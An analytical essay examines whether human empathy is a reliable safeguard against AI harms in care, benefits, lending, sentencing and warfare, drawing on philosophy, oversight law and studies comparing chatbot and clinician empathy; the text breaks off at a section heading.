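# Is human empathy a reliable safeguard against harm from AI in care and decision-making?

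## What empathy is and what a reliable safeguard must do

Empathy is the capacity to understand what another person is going through and, in some uses of the word, to feel part of it too. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often cite it as a reason to keep humans in charge. According to this empathy argument, a human should stay involved wherever AI helps with care or serious decisions, because a nurse feels for the patient and a caseworker feels for the family whose benefits are at stake, while a computer system does not. The argument is easy to agree with but hard to state exactly, partly because "empathy" covers several different things and partly because a good human quality need not make a good safety measure.

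### Four things under one name

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word "empathy" in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. By 1935 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik was complaining that the concept "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing" (quoted in Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, 2026). The psychologist Daniel Batson later counted eight uses of the term, from knowing another person's thoughts to feeling distress at another's suffering, which Zeavin lists in *Is empathy the wrong goal for computational models?* Four meanings matter most for questions about AI, and a single hospital example can illustrate them all.

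Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without sharing it. A nurse may use it to recognise that a patient facing heart surgery in the morning is afraid, because the patient is gripping the bed rail and has asked about the anaesthetic three times. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. The nurse's own chest may tighten because the patient is afraid. Compassion, which psychologists also call empathic concern, is a concern for another's welfare that moves one to help. The nurse may want the fear to ease for the patient's sake, and pull up a chair. Expressed empathy is words and behaviour that convey understanding and concern, whatever the speaker feels. The nurse may tell the patient that most people feel this way the night before.

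These four things can occur separately, though a good nurse may do them all within half a minute, which makes them look like one. Someone who knows what depression is and hears that a stranger has it can infer that the stranger feels sad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that inference as cognitive empathy, though the observer need not feel or want anything to make it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* describes empathy as often "a relatively neutral form of data gathering" about other people's experiences. People can use that information to help others or to cheat them.

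Sharing another person's feeling does not guarantee help either. Their suffering can produce what psychologists call personal distress, in which the observer feels bad without feeling bad *for* anyone. A nurse who finds a patient's terror unbearable may avoid the patient. Compassion can also arise without the shared feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a detached recognition of someone's need may be enough to produce concern, and it treats the link between affective empathy and concern as contingent, to be established by experiment. An experienced nurse may share none of a patient's fear and still stay past the end of her shift to help.

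Clinical evidence also suggests that cognitive and affective empathy are distinct. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) cites research on people who have trouble understanding what others know or believe but respond appropriately to others' emotions, and on people with the reverse pattern. It also cites brain studies in which the two involve different networks.

Machines can also have one component of empathy without the others. Many of the "empathic" systems that Schaich Borg and Read describe analyse a face on video, assign it a label such as "sad", and give the response that training has linked to that label. These systems have no information about what the person can see or believes, so they would fail the Sally–Anne test, a standard test of cognitive empathy. In it, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the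 person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. Answering correctly (the basket) requires understanding Sally's false belief, but not her feelings. Expressed empathy is easier to produce. When someone wrote about splashing bleach in an eye, ChatGPT began its reply by saying it was sorry to hear that. Users liked such answers, although Schaich Borg and Read point out that ChatGPT has no way to feel sorry.

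Much of the research on AI in medicine concerns this last kind. Howcroft and colleagues explain that health care uses a narrower idea of empathy: the practitioner understands the patient's emotional experience, without sharing it, and communicates that understanding. By "artificial empathy" they mean only the outward expression of empathy by an AI system, so a finding in this literature that a chatbot is "empathetic" is usually about its words. In one large archive of preprints, they counted 2 submissions with "empathy" or a related adjective in the title or abstract in 2015, and 328 in 2025.

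Which kinds of empathy matter depends on the job. Schaich Borg and Read compare an AI system that answers medical questions with one that provides long-term care to patients who need to feel that somebody truly cares about them. The first can do its work with a decent model of the patient's worries and suitable wording. By their standard, the second would need real feelings directed at the patient's welfare, and nobody knows how to build that. To prevent harm, somebody has to see it coming, which takes cognitive empathy among other things, and has to want to stop it, which takes compassion or a sense of duty. Expressed empathy may comfort the patient a good deal without preventing the harm.

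### The argument in four premises

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop what an AI system does. Its aim under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or halt the system.

Article 14 does not mention empathy. It asks that overseers understand the system's limits and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. The empathy argument adds a claim about what the human brings to the arrangement, and it needs four premises to get to its conclusion:

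1. People have an empathy that AI systems lack.
2. That empathy makes people notice harm and resist it.
3. It does so for the right people and the right ends.
4. People keep their empathy, and can act on it, in the roles that institutions give them.

Therefore people must stay involved in AI-assisted care and decisions.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If machines had the relevant kind of empathy, a human would add nothing in that respect. If empathy did not help people notice harm, or did not move them to act on it, it would protect no one. An overseer who sympathizes with the wrong party may do harm as a result, and one who has no power to change the outcome cannot prevent harm, however strong their empathy. Other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone to hold accountable, can still hold even if this one fails.

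The argument is also weak because its two premises are most plausible under different meanings of "empathy". "People have an empathy that AI lacks" is most plausible for affective empathy, since people most confidently deny that machines have feelings. "Empathy makes people resist harm" is most plausible for compassion. If the link between affective empathy and compassion is contingent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, both premises can be true in these different senses without supporting the conclusion. A defender can fix this by speaking of compassion throughout, but must then claim that AI lacks a concern that moves it to help. Behaviour is more direct evidence about that kind of concern than about inner feeling.

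### A chain with four links

A reliable safeguard prevents most of the harms it is meant to prevent, under the conditions in which people use it, without blocking much that is good. A protection that works in a training exercise but fails when a workplace is short-staffed is therefore unreliable, and so is one that prevents every harm by blocking everything, good and bad.

Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends ending an old man's home care, and a care worker must sign before the visits stop. The system counted his daughter as a carer because she is registered at his address, but she moved out in the spring. For the worker's empathy to save his care, four things have to happen. She has to notice the harm, perhaps by seeing that his fridge is empty and he is wearing yesterday's shirt. She has to be moved by it and want to prevent it. She has to judge correctly what to do, because signing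 the form and dropping off groceries would be kind but would leave the error in place. And her refusal to sign has to change the outcome, rather than just pass the form to a colleague who signs it.

The chance that she stops the cut in this way is a product of conditional probabilities, each one the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(moved, given notice) × P(judge rightly, given both) × P(act effectively, given all three)

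The values below are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured them for a case like this.

| Step | Invented chance | Cases still on course to be stopped, out of 100 wrongful cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 0.8 | 80 |
| The harm moves her | 0.7 | 56 |
| Judges rightly what to do | 0.8 | 45 |
| Acts effectively | 0.3 | 13 |

Although three of the four values are respectable, the result is only about 0.13, so some 87 of every 100 wrongful cuts go through. Making the worker more compassionate would change little. If every harm she noticed moved her, the result would rise only to 0.19. If she also noticed everything and always judged rightly, it would reach only 0.3, because the result cannot exceed the lowest of the four values. Raising that last value to 0.9 without changing her character would give 0.40, which is still short of "most". With four equal links, each would have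 to hold about 84 per cent of the time to stop more than half of the wrongful cuts, and about 97 per cent to stop nine in ten.

The chain leaves out cases where something other than empathy prevents the harm. A worker who felt nothing for the old man might still refuse to sign because a box on the form was empty, and the old man's care would continue.

Research on oversight in general has reached similar requirements. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Empathy bears most directly on intentions and may help with knowledge, but it supplies no causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the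 human's input by default. They also point out that a dull enough job will make a normal person's attention drift, however good their intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work could also make appropriate intentions more likely.

Home care in Australia shows how little power people may have to act on their empathy. Assessors there use a government tool that sorts older people into funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a rules-based algorithm, which is simpler than a system that learns from data. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care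 Decisions* (2026). Senator David Pocock had already asked officials what purpose assessors served if they couldn't override the tool, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were correct, so the number of people it has wronged is unknown. But assessors' empathy is very unlikely to prevent harm when they have almost no chance of acting on it effectively.

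An assessment of this safeguard should also count false alarms, where the worker blocks a sound recommendation. Ending home care can be right, for example when the man has recovered from his hip operation and somebody else needs the hours. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override system outputs that were accurate or fair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and 950 are right. With a 0.13 chance of stopping each wrong one, the worker stops about 7. If sympathy for the clients she knows also leads her to block one in twenty of the right ones, she makes about 48 mistaken refusals. Stopping those 7 might still justify the 48 mistakes, since losing care one needs is usually far worse than keeping care one could do without. But when the budget is fixed, the hours kept by clients who could do without them are taken from other people, whom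 the worker has probably never met.

### Valuable, helpful and dependable

People who discuss empathy and AI often treat three claims as one: that empathy is valuable, that it helps somewhat to prevent harm, and that others can rely on it to do so.

Empathy can be valuable even when it prevents no harm, as when a nurse sits with a dying man. Feeling cared for also has practical benefits. Schaich Borg and Read cite studies in which patients who felt that their doctors or therapists cared for them were more likely to take their medication and to share information that mattered for a diagnosis. These are good reasons to want kind people in hospitals, but they don't show how many bad decisions those people would catch.

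Empathy helps somewhat if people step in more often with it than without it, and there is decent evidence that they do. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Miho Toi and Daniel Batson played volunteers a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her classes. They told some listeners to imagine how Carol felt and others to attend to the facts. Those who attended to the facts helped much less when they expected never to see her again, while those who imagined her feelings helped at about the same rate either way. Willingness to help even when it is easy to avoid is a promising trait in somebody who has to sign off on decisions. But the experiment mainly tested the second link of the chain and supplied most of the others, since Carol's need was plain, the researchers asked for help outright, and no employer stood to lose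 by it.

Whether a safeguard is reliable depends on how often it fails in ordinary working conditions, and showing that it improves outcomes does not establish that rate. Keeping care for thirteen old men in a hundred is a real gain over keeping it for none, but a safeguard that fails the other 87 is a poor one. The psychological literature is consistent with both judgements. *Why Empathy Is Not a Reliable Source of Information* accepts that empathy drives people to help but holds that it is "not always a reliable source of information in moral decision making". *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* finds that empathy in its various forms can motivate helping, but calls it fragile towards large groups or anonymous strangers.

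Institutions will act differently depending on which claim they accept. In April 2026, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Combining safeguards this way makes sense when a protection helps but often fails. An agency convinced that a caring worker will catch its errors has less reason to pay for an appeals process, and the old man's visits then depend on whether the worker catches them.

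## The argument that people must stay involved because they feel for others

People who defend the empathy argument give different accounts of what feeling for someone does. Some think it shows people things about a case that they would otherwise miss. Others think pity stops people from doing harm. A third group thinks that being cared for requires someone who cares, so a machine could do every task correctly and still leave a patient without care. Many advocates believe all three claims, but evidence against one may not count against the others.

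### Empathy as a source of knowledge

In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Natasha Chida (2026) recalls seeing a woman with abdominal pain and constipation when she was a medical student in Miami, and deciding it was irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor repeated Chida's questions, then noticed that the woman was looking at the ground. He gently told her that she seemed worried and asked what she was thinking. The woman said her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer, and she was afraid she had it too. They spent the next fifteen minutes discussing that fear and future screening. Chida, who now directs a training programme for doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital, argues that AI reasons with the information it receives but cannot decide what deserves attention before there are any data.

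The supervisor's empathy changed the purpose of the visit, though not the diagnosis, since irritable bowel syndrome was still the most likely explanation. But Chida was in the room too, with ordinary human feelings, and she hadn't noticed that the woman was frightened. Her supervisor said "You learn how to look," and put the difference down to practice as well as caring.

Empathy can also reveal that someone had an excuse for what they did. D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022), in *The Empathy Gap*, discuss a letter to the *Guardian*'s advice column from GH, whose credit score was too low for her to buy a home for herself and her son. She had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was living with an abusive partner and had no money of her own. After she left him and learned of the default, she started paying it off at £60 a month. The scoring system registered only the missed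 payments. The columnist, Anna Tims, understood why GH had missed them and called her situation "heart rending".

D'Cruz and colleagues accept that algorithms often forecast behaviour better than people do. They cite a simple model that uses only defendants' age and missed court dates to predict whether they will turn up in court, and does so better than almost all human bail judges. But they argue that forecasting what someone will do differs from judging whether that person deserves trust. If a lender's system found that people in Tottenham repay more reliably when Spurs, the local football club, are winning, its forecasts would improve, but a losing streak would not excuse anyone who failed to repay. Abuse does excuse GH, whether or not it helps to predict her next payment, and a system trained only to forecast will take account of it only if that makes the forecasts more accurate. The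 lender could add a rule that ignores defaults from a period of documented abuse, but somebody would first have to recognise that abuse is an excuse.

The same distinction comes up in ordinary life. Whether a friend collects you from the airport on one occasion doesn't show whether he is reliable. He might fail to come because his partner has gone into anaphylactic shock, or he might remember only by luck, because the radio happened to mention airports that morning.

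The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that empathy is like a spotlight, which lights up one person and is no use for counting the rest. D'Cruz and colleagues reply that a spotlight is a poor guide for distributing disaster relief but is what we want when judging one person's character. That seems right about questions of character, but it does less to show that only empathy can answer them. A reader who felt nothing for GH could still know that people are not to blame for what they do under someone else's control. The claim that no existing system could reason about moral excuses also dates from 2022, and a language model that reads GH's letter today can explain why the abuse excuses her and why Spurs' results would not. D'Cruz and colleagues could answer that the model has not put itself in her position, but people would still have lost the advantage of being the only ones who can spot the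 excuse.

Tims also had a letter explaining the situation, which the scoring system never received. As a newspaper columnist, she could offer GH sympathy and advice but could not change the score.

A more ambitious claim is that some facts about a person can be understood only by someone who has felt similar things. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophy paper on medical AI, takes this idea from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that a good person acts from duty, whatever they feel, but he also wrote that we have a duty not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, and to cultivate the sympathy they arouse. The paper follows scholars who reconcile these views by treating sympathy as an aid to knowledge rather than a motive. On this reading, a sense of duty makes a person willing to help, and sympathy helps them recognize who needs help and what the trouble feels like.

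According to the paper, doctors need this knowledge when they decide which illnesses might explain a patient's symptoms, and again when they decide which of these to investigate or treat first. Probability alone is not enough for either decision. A doctor may test for an unlikely disease because missing it would be catastrophic, and how bad it would be depends partly on what the patient cares about. Suppose a system predicts that a cancer patient will probably die within two weeks of starting chemotherapy. Some patients would still want the treatment if they would very probably die within six months without it and it offered a small chance of living much longer. A system that advises against treatment because of its prediction does not account for that preference.

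The chemotherapy case does show that somebody has to weigh the patient's values. The obvious person is the patient herself, once she knows the odds. A doctor's empathy matters most when the patient can't easily say what she wants or nobody has thought to ask. The paper's example of IDx-DR is less convincing. This program detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and its US clearance covers only that disease in people already diagnosed with diabetes. The paper attributes such narrow limits to a lack of empathy, but a program that can only read photographs of the retina would have them with or without empathy. Chida notes that chatbots already suggest diagnoses for whatever symptoms people type in, so medical AI doesn't have to be this narrow, though chatbots may still misjudge what a missed diagnosis would mean to the patient.

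Kant's version of empathy includes a duty to seek out people one would otherwise overlook, such as the sick, the poor and the convicted. This addresses the complaint that people feel most for those who are near or similar to them, and it is good advice for cultivating empathy. But a hospital that uses empathy as a safeguard relies on the empathy its staff actually have, and most of them will not have cultivated it in this way.

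The paper also challenges Bloom's suggestion that compassion would serve us better than empathy. It argues that a compassionate person who does not understand the other person's perspective may misjudge what would help. This is a fair point, and it shows that compassion needs accurate information about the other person. Sharing their feelings is one way to get that information, but the paper admits that it has not proved it is the only way.

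Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent*, try to explain why a machine would lack this knowledge altogether. They argue that human values come from human needs, and that emotions tell us how the things we value are faring. People need attachments to others, for example, so they value trust, and being with someone they find untrustworthy feels different from being with someone they trust. An AI system has no body and no such needs, so Danielsen and Roeser conclude that it cannot develop human values or genuinely reason from them. This conclusion assumes that a system without needs cannot reason about them, which is open to doubt. A doctor who has never given birth can reason well about labour pain. By the reasoning in *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, this doctor has at least been in pain and can build on that, whereas a machine has only what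 people have said about it. How well a machine can reason from what people have said is largely an empirical question.

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch tax benefits scandal, which began around 2005. By their account, the tax authorities built an automated system that singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western immigrant backgrounds for extra checks. When the checks found a tiny mistake, the authorities blacklisted the family and demanded that it repay enormous sums. Many families were ruined financially, marriages broke up, and many children were taken from their homes. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Danielsen and Roeser argue that compassion could have alerted people to the injustice.

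Perhaps it could have, but people staffed the Dutch government throughout. People had put the racist assumptions into the system, and for years no one in government responded to the families it was ruining. The scandal is strong evidence both that decisions go badly when nobody shows compassion and that employing people does not ensure that anyone will. Danielsen and Roeser partly anticipate this problem. They accept that emotions can be biased and that xenophobia is also a feeling, so they ask people to reflect critically on their emotions instead of just following them.

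### Mercy in war

The idea that people's feelings restrain them has been most prominent in the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human's approval. Human Rights Watch (2012) called for governments to ban these weapons in advance, arguing in part that they would lack human qualities that, along with the law, act as a check on the killing of civilians.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that most people understand the pain of others because they have felt pain themselves, and so try not to inflict it needlessly. This empathy leads to compassion, which creates a deep resistance to killing. The report cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in war and concluded that many soldiers would die before they could overcome this resistance. Compassion can therefore protect people whom the law does not. For example, the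 laws of war generally permit a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a river. A soldier who sees a man like himself might lower his rifle, but a machine that followed the rules perfectly would fire.

The argument has some official support. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It recommended that states not develop or use them unless their use conforms with that right. US policy may be moving the other way. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

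The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that human soldiers also commit atrocities out of emotion. A frightened soldier may shoot a family whose car doesn't slow down at a checkpoint, and one who has just lost a friend may take revenge on the nearest village. A machine would feel neither fear nor grief. The reply is hard to dismiss because feeling for others can lead to cruelty as well as mercy. The soldier who wants revenge for his friend does feel for others, but for those on his own side.

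Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously". But it argues that people can also respect rights, do so every day, and can understand the consequences when they don't, whereas a machine can do none of this. This shows that human mercy is real, which Arkin does not deny in his reply. The dispute is over how many people soldiers spare out of pity, how many they kill out of fear or rage, and how a machine without these emotions would compare. The two numbers are hard to estimate because atrocities sometimes lead to trials and inquiries, while a soldier who decides not to shoot usually leaves no record. The Ranger's conclusion does not settle the dispute, since people who are generally reluctant to kill can still do terrible things, and armies train recruits to overcome that reluctance.

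Other parts of Human Rights Watch's case depend less on mercy. A police officer can often tell from someone's voice or face whether they are dangerous or just scared, and can talk to them until they calm down. People may also behave strangely in front of an armed robot, which could then mistake their fear for a threat. These claims concern knowledge and communication, and better technology could weaken them. The argument from mercy would still apply, because a machine that read faces well would still feel no pity.

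### Care that needs someone who cares

The argument from relationship holds that a carer's concern is part of what the patient receives, in addition to any good it does. Similarly, a birthday card from a friend means more than one with the same words sent by a company's software, because the friend remembered. Better wording from the software would not change that.

A family doctor in an Australian interview study said that a doctor's job is to give suffering meaning, and that a computer cannot do this because "there's no emotional risk from the computer", which does not know what it means to live or die. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI* (Martínez-Martínez, Martínez-Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) quotes this doctor in a review of qualitative research on AI in primary care. The review combined 13 articles from six countries, covering 316 people: 131 primary care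 physicians, 119 patients and 66 others, mostly health professionals. Worry about losing empathy, connection and trust was one of the four main themes. The reviewers had high confidence that this finding represents what people in the studies said, but it does not show that AI damages the relationship between doctor and patient. Most of the studies recruited whoever was convenient, and the search for them ended in June 2024, so many participants were probably imagining tools they had not used.

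Some of the patients' complaints were about doctors. One patient wanted a doctor who was present in the conversation "and not staring at the computer". Chida makes the same complaint as a doctor. She writes that health systems already push doctors to fill in boxes and follow protocols, and leave them too little time to observe or connect with patients. She thinks AI could probably replace the doctors who work this way. If she is right, the argument from relationship supports giving doctors more time at least as much as it supports keeping AI out of the consulting room.

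The argument also applies to fewer cases than the other two. It is persuasive when the carer and the patient know each other, as with a hospice nurse or a family doctor. It is much weaker for an official in a distant office who approves a computer's recommendation to stop an old man's home visits. The man has no relationship with that official and may never learn the official's name. The argument gives no reason to object to software making every funding decision, as long as people remain at the bedside.

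### What twenty people said about kidneys

People without a professional stake disagree about empathy, and some have conflicting views of their own. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public online between January and July 2024 about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined being community members on a hospital committee designing the rules. They first said which facts about patients ought to count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons. Each profile listed the patient's probable years of life gained, number of dependents, level of obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, time spent waiting, and number of serious crimes committed.

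The researchers built each participant's first pair around two facts that the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from earlier research in which many people had changed their answers when they saw a pair again. In the last pair, one patient had a dependent and would gain about 10 years, while the other had no dependents and would gain about 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the patient with the dependent. At the end, the interviewer asked whether AI could help medical professionals with such decisions.

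Thirteen participants thought that AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Four worried about removing the human element, including two who feared that AI would lack empathy. One said that the scariest thing would be a system that no longer saw that a "person's life has value". Eight participants, however, hoped that AI would be impartial or free of human bias. Some of them had noticed that they favoured patients with children, suspected that this was because they were parents themselves, and so distrusted their own sympathies.

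These views overlapped. One participant hoped AI would avoid human bias but also worried about losing the human element, and two of those who hoped for impartiality still wanted a person to make the final decision. Another of the four who worried about the human element said that having one dependent or two made no difference to the choice, because the suffering of a child who loses a parent is "enormous in both situations". Some readers will find this reasoning humane, while others will object that there is more suffering when two children lose a parent than when one does.

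Twenty interviews cannot show how common these views are. The participants knew from the start that the researchers were studying whether AI could help, which may have made them more favourable to it. They also chose between short lists of facts, without faces or voices, so they had less to empathise with than a nurse on a dialysis ward would. The study is more useful for showing that one person may fear AI's detachment while another wants it. One participant liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" to avoid feeling guilty about the result.

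### Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on empathy

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that the rest of us are owed something close to that guilt. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, she thinks a person should make the decision and feel how serious it is. She is thinking mainly of people who already have duties to those affected by their decisions, as doctors have to patients and judges to defendants. Her central term, taken from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, is "recognition respect", the respect people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. In her view, giving this respect requires someone to endorse the decision as their own while understanding what it will mean for this particular person's life. An AI system can produce a prison sentence or a treatment plan, but it cannot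 take responsibility for applying it to someone.

Two courts could hand down identical sentences in every case, even if a judge decides in the first, while in the second software decides and a clerk reads out the result. Both courts would make the same mistakes, so anyone who cares only about preventing harm would have no reason to prefer either. Susienka has a reason to prefer the first, because in the second nobody has faced the defendant as an equal and taken on the burden of the decision. For her, that loss remains even if human experts would agree with everything the software decided.

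Susienka's argument does involve empathy. She says that a life-changing decision "ought not leave us cold", and that humans share a vulnerability which can give rise to compassion. A judge can fall ill, lose a child, or end up in court, and the defendant knows it. This shared vulnerability is part of treating the defendant with respect, whether or not it improves the sentence. Her argument could therefore succeed even if research showed that judges' compassion never corrected an unjust sentence. That finding would seriously weaken the empathy argument, which depends on compassion preventing harm.

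She also worries about the people who hand decisions over. Judges who must apply a harsh law to a person in front of them have to keep asking whether the law is right. If software applies it, judges may stop asking, and citizens may gradually lose their sense of responsibility for how their society treats people.

Human Rights Watch makes a similar distinction in *A Hazard to Human Rights*. Its objection from human dignity is about how a weapon decides to kill, so it would apply even if the weapon never made an error. The report quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who thought that a human being had to take on the burden of each life lost. It also quotes Pope Francis, who said in a December 2023 address that autonomous weapons can "never be morally responsible subjects" and called for consistent human oversight of them. He reasoned that only humans have the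 capacity for moral judgement, which is a larger claim than that they feel for others. D'Cruz and colleagues make a related point about loan decisions. A lender may regard "too risky" as a forecast, but a person refused a loan hears a verdict on their character and wants whoever gives it to have considered their reasons.

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason for human involvement that does not depend on respect or feeling. It concerns hard choices, where each option is better in some ways, neither is better overall, and yet they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". A choice between a career in medicine and one in architecture may be like this. Chang thinks the options themselves rule out flipping a coin in a hard choice, but not when the chooser is merely uncertain which option is better or cannot compare them at all. Current AI design allows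 for uncertainty but not for parity, so she proposes machines that recognise hard choices, as a new way of bringing humans into the process. The last pair of kidney patients, one with 10 years and a dependent and the other with 20 years, might be an example. If so, the reason to involve a person is the structure of the choice, and it would apply equally to someone who felt nothing for either patient.

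None of these arguments implies that it is enough for a person to sign off on an AI's decision. Susienka considers a compromise in which AI recommends and a person may override it, but she doubts that this would protect anyone's dignity. She thinks people under pressure to be efficient would rarely override the AI and might become "moral crumple zones", a phrase she takes from a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung. It describes people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. A right to a human decision in her sense therefore requires someone to think about the case and make the decision their own, which is more than most human oversight provides. A judge who has to hear forty cases in a morning may not manage that either.

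Requiring human decisions could also harm people. If, to use invented figures, software would wrongly imprison two in every hundred defendants and human judges would wrongly imprison five, giving all hundred a human decision would send three more innocent people to prison, and those three might not feel respected. Susienka accepts that AI will sometimes be the best option, and wants the public to debate when to use it. She also accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and would let them have one.

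## Whether people are more empathetic than AI systems

The empathy argument assumes that people have empathy that AI systems lack. In 2019, the Topol Review, a government-commissioned plan for technology in Britain's National Health Service, described empathy and compassion as essential human skills that AI could not replicate. Since 2023, researchers have asked people to rate replies from doctors and chatbots without telling them which is which, and the chatbots usually score higher for empathy. These experiments measure expressed empathy, so a chatbot could score higher without feeling anything.

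### Chatbots against clinicians

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared healthcare workers with chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Researchers typically gave ChatGPT a question that a real patient had emailed to a clinic or posted online, then asked raters to score its reply and a human's reply for empathy, often from 1 to 5. In 13 of the studies, at least one chatbot scored higher than the humans by a statistically significant margin, and the other two studies both involved dermatologists.

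The reviewers then pooled 13 studies, though not the same 13. They left out one that favoured chatbots, because it tested two versions of ChatGPT on the same questions, and one that favoured dermatologists, because it lacked the figures they needed. Since the studies used different scales, the reviewers divided each gap in average scores by the typical spread of the scores:

standardised difference = (average AI score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation

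The pooled result was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.54 to 1.20. The reviewers equate this to about 2 points on a 10-point scale. They also put the chance that a randomly drawn chatbot reply would seem more empathetic than a randomly drawn human one at 73 per cent, which leaves the human reply ahead in about 27 per cent of pairs. (For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the 73 per cent figure is Φ(0.87/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.)

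That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and a new clinic could easily get a result outside it. Individual studies ranged from a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists to a lead of 2.08 for ChatGPT when it answered complaints in place of patient relations officers. The reviewers estimate that 97 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. GPT-4 led by 1.03 across nine studies. The older GPT-3.5 led by 0.51 across four, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16, so it may have had no advantage.

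The results depend heavily on which humans the chatbot is compared with. In the best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues, raters judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's replies empathetic and only 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. But those doctors were answering strangers for free on AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Only two of the 15 studies used replies from staff who were writing to their own patients and had access to their records. ChatGPT scored 0.48 higher than the staff in one and 0.99 lower in the other. Two studies can't settle the question, but these come closest to ordinary care, and the chatbot did worse in both than in the pooled result.

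The measurements were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated methods, most often a single question. The other used an established ten-item questionnaire, the CARE scale, which runs from 10 to 50, and ChatGPT led by 1.38 points. That is a standardised difference of 0.15, the smallest lead for AI in the pool, although the study used only four patient emails. The raters were other patients standing in, health workers, students or members of the public, never the patient who had asked the question. They also judged only text, even in a Chinese hospital study where patients had spoken aloud to the system. A transcript would not show a nurse sitting down and waiting for a frightened patient to speak. On the other hand, both ChatGPT models are now several generations old, so these studies may understate how well a chatbot can write.

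In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) examined what readers were responding to. Trained students, who did not know that a chatbot was involved, coded both sets of replies to 65 of the AskDocs questions. The chatbot offered more validation and reassurance, and showed more signs of having listened. Doctors scored higher only for telling people what to do and for seeming rushed. On a three-point scale of how rushed the replies seemed, doctors averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11, so time may explain some of the chatbot's advantage. In a plastic surgery study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers beat those of the staff, but its brief answers had no significant lead.

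One exchange in this set suggests that sounding empathetic is different from understanding what someone fears. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that people not treated in infancy live to 35 on average. The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but it never mentioned the number. The doctor explained that the figure was for people who never get treated, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." The doctor had identified what was causing the panic, which is cognitive empathy, and counting comforting phrases could miss it. This is only one case, however, and readers clearly preferred the chatbot across the whole set.

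In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton proposes an explanation for how AI can write so well about feelings it doesn't have. When hundreds of people guess the weight of an animal at a fair, the average is more accurate than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Language models learn from many people consoling each other, and may average out individual clumsiness in the same way. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. If he is right, a chatbot that outperforms a tired doctor is drawing on something like the pooled skill of other people.

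### The same reply under two labels

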